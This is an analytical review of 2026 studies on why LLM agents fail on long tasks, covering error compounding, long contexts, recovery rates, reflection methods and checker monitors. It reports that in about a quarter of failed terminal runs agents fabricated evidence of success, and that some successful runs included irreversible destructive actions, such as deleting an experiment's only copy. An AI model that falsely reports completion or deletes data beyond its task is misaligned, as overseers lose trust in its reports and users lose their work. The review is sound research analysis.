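Explicit reminders may help agents even when they already have the right information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact although the current one is in their context. Keeping an explicit record of the current state helped, but turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. The model answered 84% of 50 questions correctly without reasoning and 76% with it, a difference that could be chance.

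Inherited errors also make accuracy curves harder to interpret. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine older models on synthetic tasks, including a ReAct loop that followed a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal reports that agents seldom recovered after a first error, so part of the decline may be a single error counted again at every later step.

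There is also evidence that models can complete long chains of steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as a challenge to pessimism about compounding errors. But the method sampled the basic operations repeatedly to make them reliable, and the task's state was explicit enough to check bit by bit, which is rarely true of research or coding tasks.

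### Longer contexts

Long contexts are a problem for many models even when they contain no errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points from the shorter to the longer. One model did not decline. On *AgentLongBench* (2026), which uses records of agents' interactions, open-weight models were close to useless by a million tokens.

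The content of the context matters as well as its length. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the counter that had never failed before failed in all 20 runs, with prompts of at most about 24,000 tokens. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer history. Those agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, so self-conditioning may explain some of the apparent effect of length.

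A longer context may also weaken the protection that thinking gives. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made models reason more briefly and check their work less often. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short contexts, but models given that sentence were still more accurate when the context was short.

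Cutting the history works poorly when later steps depend on it. Mittal cut the context to a window of recent history plus a carried-over record of the task's state, and found that success fell faster with task length, the opposite of the sliding window's effect on the running sum. Mittal attributes this to the agent no longer being able to draw on its earlier reasoning. *AgentLongBench* likewise found that systems that retrieved only parts of the history did worse on long tasks than models that read all of it, because every earlier constraint mattered to the answer. Shortening the text while preserving its content seems safer. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), models that continued from condensed versions of earlier reasoning succeeded in 166 of 174 cases, compared with 165 with the originals. The success rate with the originals was too high for the test to show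 much benefit, but condensing did little harm.

### What thinking models change for fresh contexts

The Qwen3 thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' test did not self-condition, but the harness deleted their thinking from earlier turns, which already gave them a partly fresh context. If thinking models also do not self-condition when that text is kept, one argument for fresh contexts is much weaker, because hiding old mistakes would gain nothing. Many agents, including Codex, do keep it, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping old thinking improved Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on multi-turn tool-use tasks. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the text that was missing from Sinha and colleagues' test.

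More reasoning may not correct errors that come from false beliefs or changed files. GPT-5, a reasoning model, still spent 16 steps writing pages into the wrong folder. It could not have found the mistake by thinking without a new observation, so a fresh context would have helped only if it had led the agent to look again.

The case for fresh contexts therefore depends more on avoiding length and clutter than it did before thinking models. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating reasoning steps in separate subtasks improved reliability on long puzzles more than truncating the context did.

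Evidence that failed attempts make later ones worse is weaker than it may appear. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) modelled a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the context and infers that they raise the error rate per step sevenfold. But the model had one free parameter and only one remaining number to fit, so a close fit was guaranteed. Yang also reports that an agent that started afresh each time solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, where independence would predict 86.7%. Some tasks are too hard for a given agent, which could explain the first gap too.

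When the harness deleted the failed call and let Gumaan's small models try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, and task success did not change. Deleting the call restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most probable answer will give the same answer to the same text. A retry needs some new information, such as a note of what went wrong. For these models, the note worked best when it left out the failed call itself.

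## What records of real runs show about first mistakes and recovery

Unlike the running-sum task, real tasks give an agent error messages and test results that can expose a mistake. Several research groups have examined records of runs on real tasks step by step to find when agents first go wrong and how often they recover. The main studies, all from 2026, reach different conclusions about whether failures start with one early mistake or build up gradually.

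### Early errors in terminal runs

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Seven models attempted the same 89 tasks in three harnesses, succeeding in 610 runs and failing in 1,184. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but two people read each failed run independently and settled every label.

In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered (the lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message.

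| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The decisive error typically came in the first quarter of the run. In runs where a visible sign appeared, the first came about ten steps after the error. The median gap between a run's decisive error and the point where the agent could no longer save the run was only one step, although the difference between the medians for those two points is five. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

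Zhao and colleagues traced the decisive error in 57.9% of the failures to available information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. The most common type, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an assumption about the task or environment that the agent acted on without checking. Neglected requirements made up another 14.9%. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of the failures, and outside obstacles for most of the rest. Misused information was the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and harness, though its share ranged from 44% to 80%.

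One of their examples shows how small such a mistake can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, /srv/shared. It first tried with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error because the shell could not find a program of that name. The agent misread this as a lack of permission. Its next command was meant to create the folder without `sudo` and, only if that succeeded, use `sudo` to add a user group. The same `sudo` error appeared, so the folder must already have existed. The agent nevertheless concluded that it could not create the folder and made one in its home directory instead. In the log, that directory is /root, the administrator's home, so the agent very probably had every permission it needed.

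Annotators chose these labels in hindsight, which may make errors look earlier and more decisive than they were. Someone who knows that a run failed can usually trace the failure back to some early choice, and in this study every failed run has a decisive error. Where the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, undoing the marked step might not have helped, since the agent would probably have had the same difficulty again. A direct test, which Zhao and colleagues did not run, would restart agents from just before and just after the marked step and compare how often they succeed.

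Errors were also common in runs that succeeded. In 71% of those runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, and the recovery took a median of five steps. Failed recovery attempts lasted a median of 12 steps.

Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible sign of an error (74% and 72%). But in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones, the agent responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends less on whether a sign appears than on whether the agent acts on it. However, the comparison favours the successful runs, because they never reach a point where recovery is impossible and so a response at any time counts. Failed runs have often passed that point before the first sign appears.

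Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in, the point past which the agent could no longer recover. In 24%, the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26%, it fabricated evidence of success at some point, usually at or after lock-in, so an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it has.

### How often agents recover from a first mistake

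Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the first mistake instead of the decisive error. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench (fixing reported bugs in real software) and 102 on BixBench (analysing biological data). Their annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

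Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs with a first mistake. This figure mostly reflects terminal tasks, which made up about three-quarters of those runs. After a mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software engineering runs but only 19% of terminal runs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can see from a failing test or a traceback that something is wrong, and from a passing test that the repair worked. Terminal tasks often lack both kinds of feedback. Language models judged whether the agents' reasoning acknowledged a mistake, and by that measure, noticing one made little difference by itself. In terminal tasks, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed the mistake and in 16% when they did not. In software engineering, the figure was 76% either way.

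The published shares also imply that agents solved about half of the terminal tasks when annotators found no mistake, but only 19% when they found one. In software engineering the figures were about 77% and 72%, so a labelled mistake made little difference. This fits the explanation from feedback, but it also means that the first mistake in a software run usually doesn't decide the outcome.

The two studies are not fully independent, because they used the same terminal benchmark, largely the same models, and public collections of runs. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that about 90% of runs contained an error, compared with 45% of Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs. Among successful runs, the shares were 71% and 23%. Rahman and colleagues use a much stricter definition of a mistake, and any claim about how often agents recover depends on that definition. The recovery rates are closer: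 agents rescued about 27% of the runs with an error in Zhao and colleagues' study and 19% in Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs.

Neither figure measures r, the share of mistakes that agents repair in the earlier formula for success with recovery, because an agent that makes several mistakes may have to repair all of them to save the run. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones, and its labels imply about three fresh mistakes in each run that had any. If an agent must repair all three and has the same chance each time, rescuing 30% of runs means repairing about two-thirds of mistakes, because 0.67³ is about 0.30. This estimate is rough, but it shows that agents can repair most of their mistakes and still fail in most of the runs that contain them.

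An agent can also do damage while solving a task. In one run that passed its test, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. The step labels often miss this kind of harm, as annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct.

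### Wrong steps that follow wrong steps

Because annotators had labelled every step of the coding runs, Rahman and colleagues could measure how often one wrong step follows another. Let a be the chance that a step is wrong after a correct step, and b the chance that it is wrong after a wrong one. If w is the overall share of wrong steps, and it stays steady through the run, then

w = a(1 − w) + bw,

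which gives

w = a / (1 + a − b).

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Implied share of wrong steps (w) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share the annotators counted | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The implied shares come close to the actual counts. The table also shows that most wrong steps come in short bursts, which last 1 / (1 − b) steps on average, or about 1.7 in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal tasks. But as the website run showed, an agent can take a correct-looking step after a burst without having repaired the damage.

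A wrong step was therefore 13.7 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one in software engineering, and 10.9 times as likely in terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe this as errors spreading, but differences between runs could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that nine runs in ten are easy, with 1% of their steps wrong, that the tenth is hard, with 60% wrong, and that no step affects the next. Most wrong steps then come from hard runs, where the next step is also likely to be wrong. Across all the runs, the next step is wrong 52% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a correct one, so an error is about 15 times as likely after a wrong step even though no error causes another.

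The real runs differ in this way too. Of the 2,416 coding runs, 1,328 contain no wrong step, which lowers the error rate after correct steps. If runs with and without mistakes are about equally long, leaving out the clean ones raises that rate to about 7% in software engineering and 14% in terminal tasks, and the ratios fall to about six and four. The correction is crude, since some clean runs were lucky and the remaining runs still differ in difficulty, but it suggests that differences between runs account for a good part of the gap.

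Some of the rest may come from how annotators count. If an agent takes four steps to carry out one bad plan, they may mark all four as wrong. Rahman and colleagues' own analysis supports this explanation, as the share of mistakes that their judge classed as fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Many of the later mistakes therefore followed from earlier ones, and they don't show that the agent had become more prone to new ones.

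### The same model on the same task

Lee compares the same model's successes and failures on the same task, which removes such differences in difficulty. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks with office, web and programming tools. Each model attempted each task three times, and the comparison uses the 515 pairs of model and task with at least one success and one failure.

For each task, Lee counted a tool as usual if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score is the number of usual tools it used, divided by the number of tools that were either usual or used in that run. If a task has three usual tools and an agent uses all three and one other, the run scores 3/4.

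Lee concludes from the data that agents drift gradually off course, and rules out a single early mistake as the cause. If one early mistake decided a run, failed runs should score lower from early on, but Lee found no statistically significant gap at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through. Successful runs were ahead by 0.015 at 75% and by 0.039 at the end. The point at which an agent first used an unusual tool also did not predict whether it would succeed.

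Lee measured the 22.7-point link between one unusual call and the next within single runs, so it can't come from some runs being harder throughout than others. The raw gaps in Rahman and colleagues' data are larger, at 37 points in software engineering and 53 in terminal tasks, but the studies measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Lee's result is still some evidence that steps remain linked after accounting for differences between runs.

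The case against early mistakes is weaker than Lee makes it. The score depends only on which tools an agent used, not on how it used them. GPT-5's mistake in the website run would not have affected the score, because changing directory and writing pages both use the shell. An agent that opens the wrong file or enters the wrong date scores as well as one that gets them right. If such a mistake leads the agent to look for other tools ten steps later, the score shows drift in the second half of the run even though the cause was in the first. Lee's estimate of the gap at the halfway point was also 0.012, with a p-value of 0.09, which doesn't rule out a small early difference.

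Comparing runs at the same percentage of their length is also a problem, as Lee's own example shows. The model GLM-4.6 created a milestone in a code repository in 6 steps in one run. In a failed attempt at the same task, it chose the same first five tools, switched to another way of fetching web pages at step 6, and then made 32 more unusual calls without ever writing the required file. A comparison at the halfway mark would match step 3 of the successful run with step 19 of the failed one. The failed run also looks more like the result of one wrong choice than of gradual drift.

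Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that stray furthest from the usual tools would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. A monitor would identify these runs by checking each one three-quarters of the way through. The estimate comes from a statistical model rather than actual restarts, and it assumes that the new runs would keep to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do.

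Simply trying again might achieve about half of that gain, since runs in this sample succeeded 49% of the time on average. The sample also contains only tasks that the model sometimes solved. In 65% of all pairs of model and task, the model failed every time, and a monitor that couldn't recognise those cases would waste many of its restarts on them. Each restart also adds most of an extra run, because the agent has already done three-quarters of the work by then.

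### One early mistake or gradual drift

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different events.

| Study | Models | What counts as going wrong | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven, from 2025 | The error that, in hindsight, decided the failure | Median step 7 of 27 |
| Rahman and colleagues | For coding, five of the same seven | The first step that was wrong on the evidence then available | About step 7 of 24 in terminal tasks, step 14 of 23 in software engineering |
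| Lee | 22, up to late 2025 | Use of tools that most successful runs did not need | No clear gap until three-quarters of the way through |

All three studies could be right about the same run, because an agent can adopt a false premise at step 7, work sensibly from it for ten steps, and use unusual tools only when something breaks. The table also shows that early first mistakes occur mainly in terminal tasks. In software engineering, the typical first mistake comes after the midpoint, perhaps because agents spend the first part of a run reading code. In Mittal's synthetic tasks, which used older models, the first error tended to come about a third of the way through.

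Researchers still disagree about whether every failed run contains a decisive error. Zhao and colleagues found one in every failed run they studied, but Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked no step as wrong in about 43% of theirs. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually over several weak decisions, which would support Lee. But the lack of a marked mistake is weak evidence that a failure was gradual. The agent may have run out of steps, written a fix that looked right but failed the benchmark's tests, or made a mistake too subtle for the annotators to notice. Rahman and colleagues' stricter definition also makes it more likely that a run will have no step marked as wrong. Even experts found it hard to agree completely on the labels, and the best of six frontier models picked the same first mistake as the annotators in fewer than a third of the coding runs.

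A run can also contain several serious mistakes, the first of which does no harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the causes of 95 failures and compared them with earlier labels. In most cases where it placed the cause later than the label did, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different fault that they never corrected led to the failure. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed. A method that always attributes failure to the first mistake, or to a single cause, would misdiagnose such runs.

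On balance, the evidence suggests that early false premises are a common cause of failure in terminal work, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Zhao and colleagues based their result on a careful reading of what agents believed and did, and Lee's tool counts can't be used to disprove it. Lee's comparison is less affected by differences in difficulty, but it can't show that a run has gone off course until the agent starts using different tools.

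In a hierarchical design, a false premise adopted in the first few steps may reach every worker through the orchestrator's briefs. Gradual drift should be easier to contain because each worker has a shorter run.

### Differences between tasks and harnesses

How soon agents break down depends heavily on the kind of task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, making tasks longer in controlled stages by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Success held up or fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On websites the drop came after very few added subtasks, while in operating systems and databases the agents performed moderately well for longer. The robot's success fell steeply with even small increases in task length. For example, an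 agent could reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when a task needed three steps in sequence.

A sudden drop doesn't fit the constant error rate of the pⁿ formula. It suggests that later subtasks are harder or that earlier ones interfere with them, but not which. The stages are also hard to compare between domains, because one added subtask might be one or two permission checks in an operating system but several filtering operations in a database.

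Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures by cause, and a large share fell under bad plans for parts of the task, limited memory or forgotten instructions. They argue that early planning errors are especially damaging because later actions depend on them. The classification is less well supported than the success rates because they checked it against only one person's labels on 40 runs. Still, it is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' finding that reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes.

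The harness can matter as much as the model. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs in one harness and 40% in another, while GPT-5's pass rate ranged from 34% to 45%. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found the same pattern of missed and unrepaired mistakes in all four harnesses they examined, and attribute the remaining differences to the tasks. These findings can both be true if a better harness prevents some mistakes, or helps the agent finish the task, without making it much better at noticing its own mistakes.

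### Newer models

Most of these step-by-step records come from agents using models released in 2025, and those agents failed often. The best combination in Zhao and colleagues' study passed 45% of its runs. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solve 82% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, with a single attempt per task. These success rates don't show whether newer models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. The newer models' remaining failures may also have different causes, since the failures that disappear first are probably those a simple check would have prevented.

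Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer the best comparison across model generations in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, although they did not record where each run went wrong. The Princeton University group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA, attempted in a ReAct-style loop, and 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench.

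One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task. If p is its success rate on a task, the score for that task is

C = (2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores on this measure remained low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. A combined measure of reliability also covers properties such as calibration and sensitivity to wording. Over the two years, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose on both.

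On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the Princeton group publishes its results, GPT-5.5 has 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% accuracy and a score of 0.84 on another. The consistency score also reflects how similar the agent's actions and resource use are across attempts. Even a strong model may therefore solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so many failures depend on what happens during the run.

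Newer agents can recover from some errors despite their low consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and most models lost little accuracy. However, those faults come with a timeout or an error message. The silent errors in Zhao and colleagues' runs come with no such signal, so a model could do very well on the Princeton test and still build a website in the wrong folder.

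The most direct evidence on how 2026 models go wrong comes from *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with large collections of tools. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually made some progress before they failed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's classified failures and 71.3% of Gemini's, the agent then left every known route to a solution and did not return to one. *PlanBench-XL* calls this drift, but it describes many of these failures as starting with a single unproductive step that leads the agent away. The decisive error therefore comes later than in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but the failure is still not gradual.

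Rahman and colleagues' 102 biology runs also include newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside several from 2025. The agents in these runs often missed their mistakes and rarely recovered from them. But fewer than 40 of the runs contained a mistake, and only the final answer was graded, so an agent had no test results to guide a repair. None of the studies includes the models with time horizons of about a working week in METR's latest measurements.

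## Reflection and checking within a run

An agent can recover from a mistake only if something makes it recheck its work. Developers use "reflection" for at least four ways of doing this, which differ mainly in what new information the model gets after the mistake.

| Practice | New information | In the website run |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading one's own work | None, only more reasoning about the same text | The model reads the empty output again |
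| Reacting to an error message | An observation from the environment | Git's complaint at step 23 |
| Retrying after a failed attempt, with notes | The fact that the attempt failed, and a record of what it tried | A second attempt starts with a note to check the folder |
| Review by a separate checker | A second judgement, plus the results of any tests the checker runs | A script reports that the folder is not a repository |

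Reflection and checking can overlap, since a model that rereads its work may then run a command to check it. A checker that only reads the agent's record has no more evidence than the agent had.

### Reflexion and retrying with notes

The best-known method of retrying with notes comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It works in a cycle:

1. An actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
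2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and the score, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The harness stores the note, keeping at most the last one to three, and resets the environment. The actor then starts again with the notes in its context.

The source of the score depended on the task. On HotpotQA, a program compared the answer with the correct one. In ALFWorld, the household game, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had used more than 30 actions or kept repeating one action with the same result. For programming, the model wrote its own tests.

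With the notes, agents completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of trials. Agents that had the same resets but no notes stopped improving after about the sixth trial. The comparison is fair because both groups could retry.

In one published example, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, overlooked the lamp there, and tried to use a nonexistent lamp at desk 2. In its note afterwards, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug first, and succeeded. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, while the lesson about the order was wrong but did no harm.

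Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 without either and 34 with both. It still solved 30 with tests but no notes, and only 26 with notes but no tests, because it could not tell when a program was already right and made harmful edits. These differences are only four problems each, so they are weak evidence alone. On a set of easier Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. On WebShop, the simulated shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the notes weren't helping.

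The reset matters as much as the notes, because it clears the environment as well as the context, but many real tasks have no reset. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an adaptation that moves the whole cycle inside a single run, scoring each action and keeping the last three notes. Such an agent has to act on its notes in an environment its earlier mistakes may already have changed.

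### Rereading without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction without a score. They asked a model to answer a question, then review its answer for problems and answer again, up to twice. In a second version, a program that knew the correct answer stopped the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With correct answers deciding when to stop |
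|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every score fell when the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

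The last column is weak evidence of self-correction, because the program never lets the model change a right answer and tells it when an answer is wrong. The common-sense test has five options per question. After a wrong answer, picking two of the other four options at random would find the right one half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%. The model scored 89.7%, which is only slightly better.

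Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that rely on knowing the correct answers. Reflexion did so in its HotpotQA experiment, but in programming its feedback came from tests that the model had written and run. Huang and colleagues also argue that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, several copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

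### Reasoning models

Both studies used models from 2023, which predate thinking models (many papers call these reasoning models). The newer models often check an answer they have just reached, so they might be better at correcting themselves.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They marked every point where a model arrived at a possible answer and counted the text that followed as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

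The 2% figure understates how well reflection works, because a right answer leaves nothing to correct. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means reflection repaired 15% of the wrong answers. The method also doesn't count corrections a model makes before its first answer, and much of the useful checking may happen then.

A training experiment supports this reading. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. Solutions with more reflection produced better models, with a difference of about 4 points between the earliest and latest cutoffs. Nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections.

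*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Each answered a question, then saw the question and their answer again and could revise it. On multiple-choice mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%, and none of the five main models improved significantly over answering afresh. All five got worse at guessing the star rating of a film review. Additional tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Human annotators improved on both tasks, from 83% to 88% in mathematics.

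Tao and colleagues attribute the models' results to a lack of new information, arguing that rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. But the people in the experiment received no new information either, and they improved. Someone can find an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum, since the numbers already determine the answer. The explanation therefore holds only if a model has already got what it can from the question by the time it first answers. This seems plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, but less so for models that answer briefly.

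Researchers also disagree about which part of self-correction fails. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models can often fix an error but struggle to find it. Tao and colleagues told models which answers were wrong. Some models then did better than random reshuffling would, but others did worse, so finding the error would not have been enough for them.

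Other studies of reasoning models also found that self-checking rarely corrects errors, which is consistent with the failure of the self-checking prompt in the running-sum experiment. When *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) forced models to reconsider wrong answers, most corrected fewer than 5% of them, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected somewhat more, but still fewer than 10%. *FoE* (2026) found that self-reflection corrected very few of the errors in models' reasoning, and that genuine corrections became rarer in the later solutions a model tried.

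Training models specifically to correct themselves may help more. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that accuracy and self-correction both improved when models were trained on their own successful critiques and then rewarded for effective reflection. The method needs problems with known answers, and it helped models of 1.5 billion parameters only a little. It also sometimes led models to change steps that were already valid.

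Retrying with feedback still helps reasoning models. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran eight models as both ReAct and Reflexion agents. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 84% with ReAct to 96% with Reflexion on household tasks, and from 78% to 98% in web shopping, where the original Reflexion experiment had found no benefit. Reasoning models levelled off after one or two rounds of reflection, while other models often needed four or five. Some of the gain probably comes from having several attempts. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy at selecting tools fell from 62% to 18% under Reflexion.

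Reasoning models thus seem to make fewer mistakes, but they still fix few of them by rereading finished work. Most of this evidence comes from questions with a single answer, where the model could not run commands to check its work as an agent can.

### False lessons from random faults

Notes can also do harm, particularly when there is nothing to learn from a failure. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) made tools fail at random while agents carried out 20 short tasks, such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. In the setting that tested recovery, about 17.5% of tool calls ran into timeouts, rate limits, or incomplete or outdated data. The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). The Reflexion agent recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%) and made more extra calls per fault (1.8 against 1.2).

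The numbers are small enough that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the two agents were equally good at recovering. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. Gupta suggests that ReAct did better because its way of retrying is simpler, but did not test this.

A false lesson is one way this could happen. Suppose a flight search times out for a reason unrelated to the request. The best response is to send the same call again. If faults are independent across calls, the second call works 82.5% of the time, about as often as the ReAct agent recovered. A Reflexion agent first has to write down what went wrong, but the record doesn't show the cause. The model may make up a plausible one, such as the tool not accepting dates in that format. The agent then changes a correct date or stops using the search. The fault affected only one call, but the note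 stays in the context and can mislead the agent at every step until the harness removes it.

An experimenter could test this by deleting the notes written after random faults and seeing whether recovery improves. If this explanation is right, it would also account for Zhou and colleagues' better results, since they did not inject faults and their agents' failures more often had a cause worth noting.

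Gumaan's small models had the opposite problem: they repeated calls that were bound to fail again. A single failed call often doesn't show whether the failure is temporary, but a second identical call may. When a call times out, a harness could therefore repeat it before asking the model to explain the failure, if repeating it is safe. Repeating a payment may not be, because the first one may have gone through despite the timeout.

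### Can a checker find the mistake?

A separate checker can review a run without interrupting the agent, but it has to recognise a mistake before the damage becomes hard to undo. Zhao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do this on their terminal runs. They gave it the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered. The test used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

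The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the cases in which the run was already lost if it was given just the task's name, and only 28.8% if it was also given the task's main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped most with mistakes that look reasonable in themselves:

| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task's name only | Caught with its requirements |
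|---|---|---|
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

The figure of at most 8.7% does not count heavily against the monitor, which was asked whether the run had *already* passed lock-in. A perfect monitor would therefore have flagged no run early. In many failed runs, lock-in also came at the same step as the decisive error, which left no time for a warning. A monitor that looked for unchecked assumptions might give earlier warnings, though perhaps with more false alarms. The more serious weakness is that the monitor missed over two-thirds of the runs that were already lost. It also could only read, so at step 3 of the website run it would have had no more information than the agent.

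Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models the easier task of reading a complete run and identifying the first mistake. On software engineering runs with a mistake, the models chose the same step as the human annotators between 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. On terminal runs, the range was 22.7% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 did best. The models were often close. For example, GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the runs in both domains. That may be good enough for a person debugging a run, but a program that rewinds the agent automatically would sometimes not go back far enough to remove the mistake.

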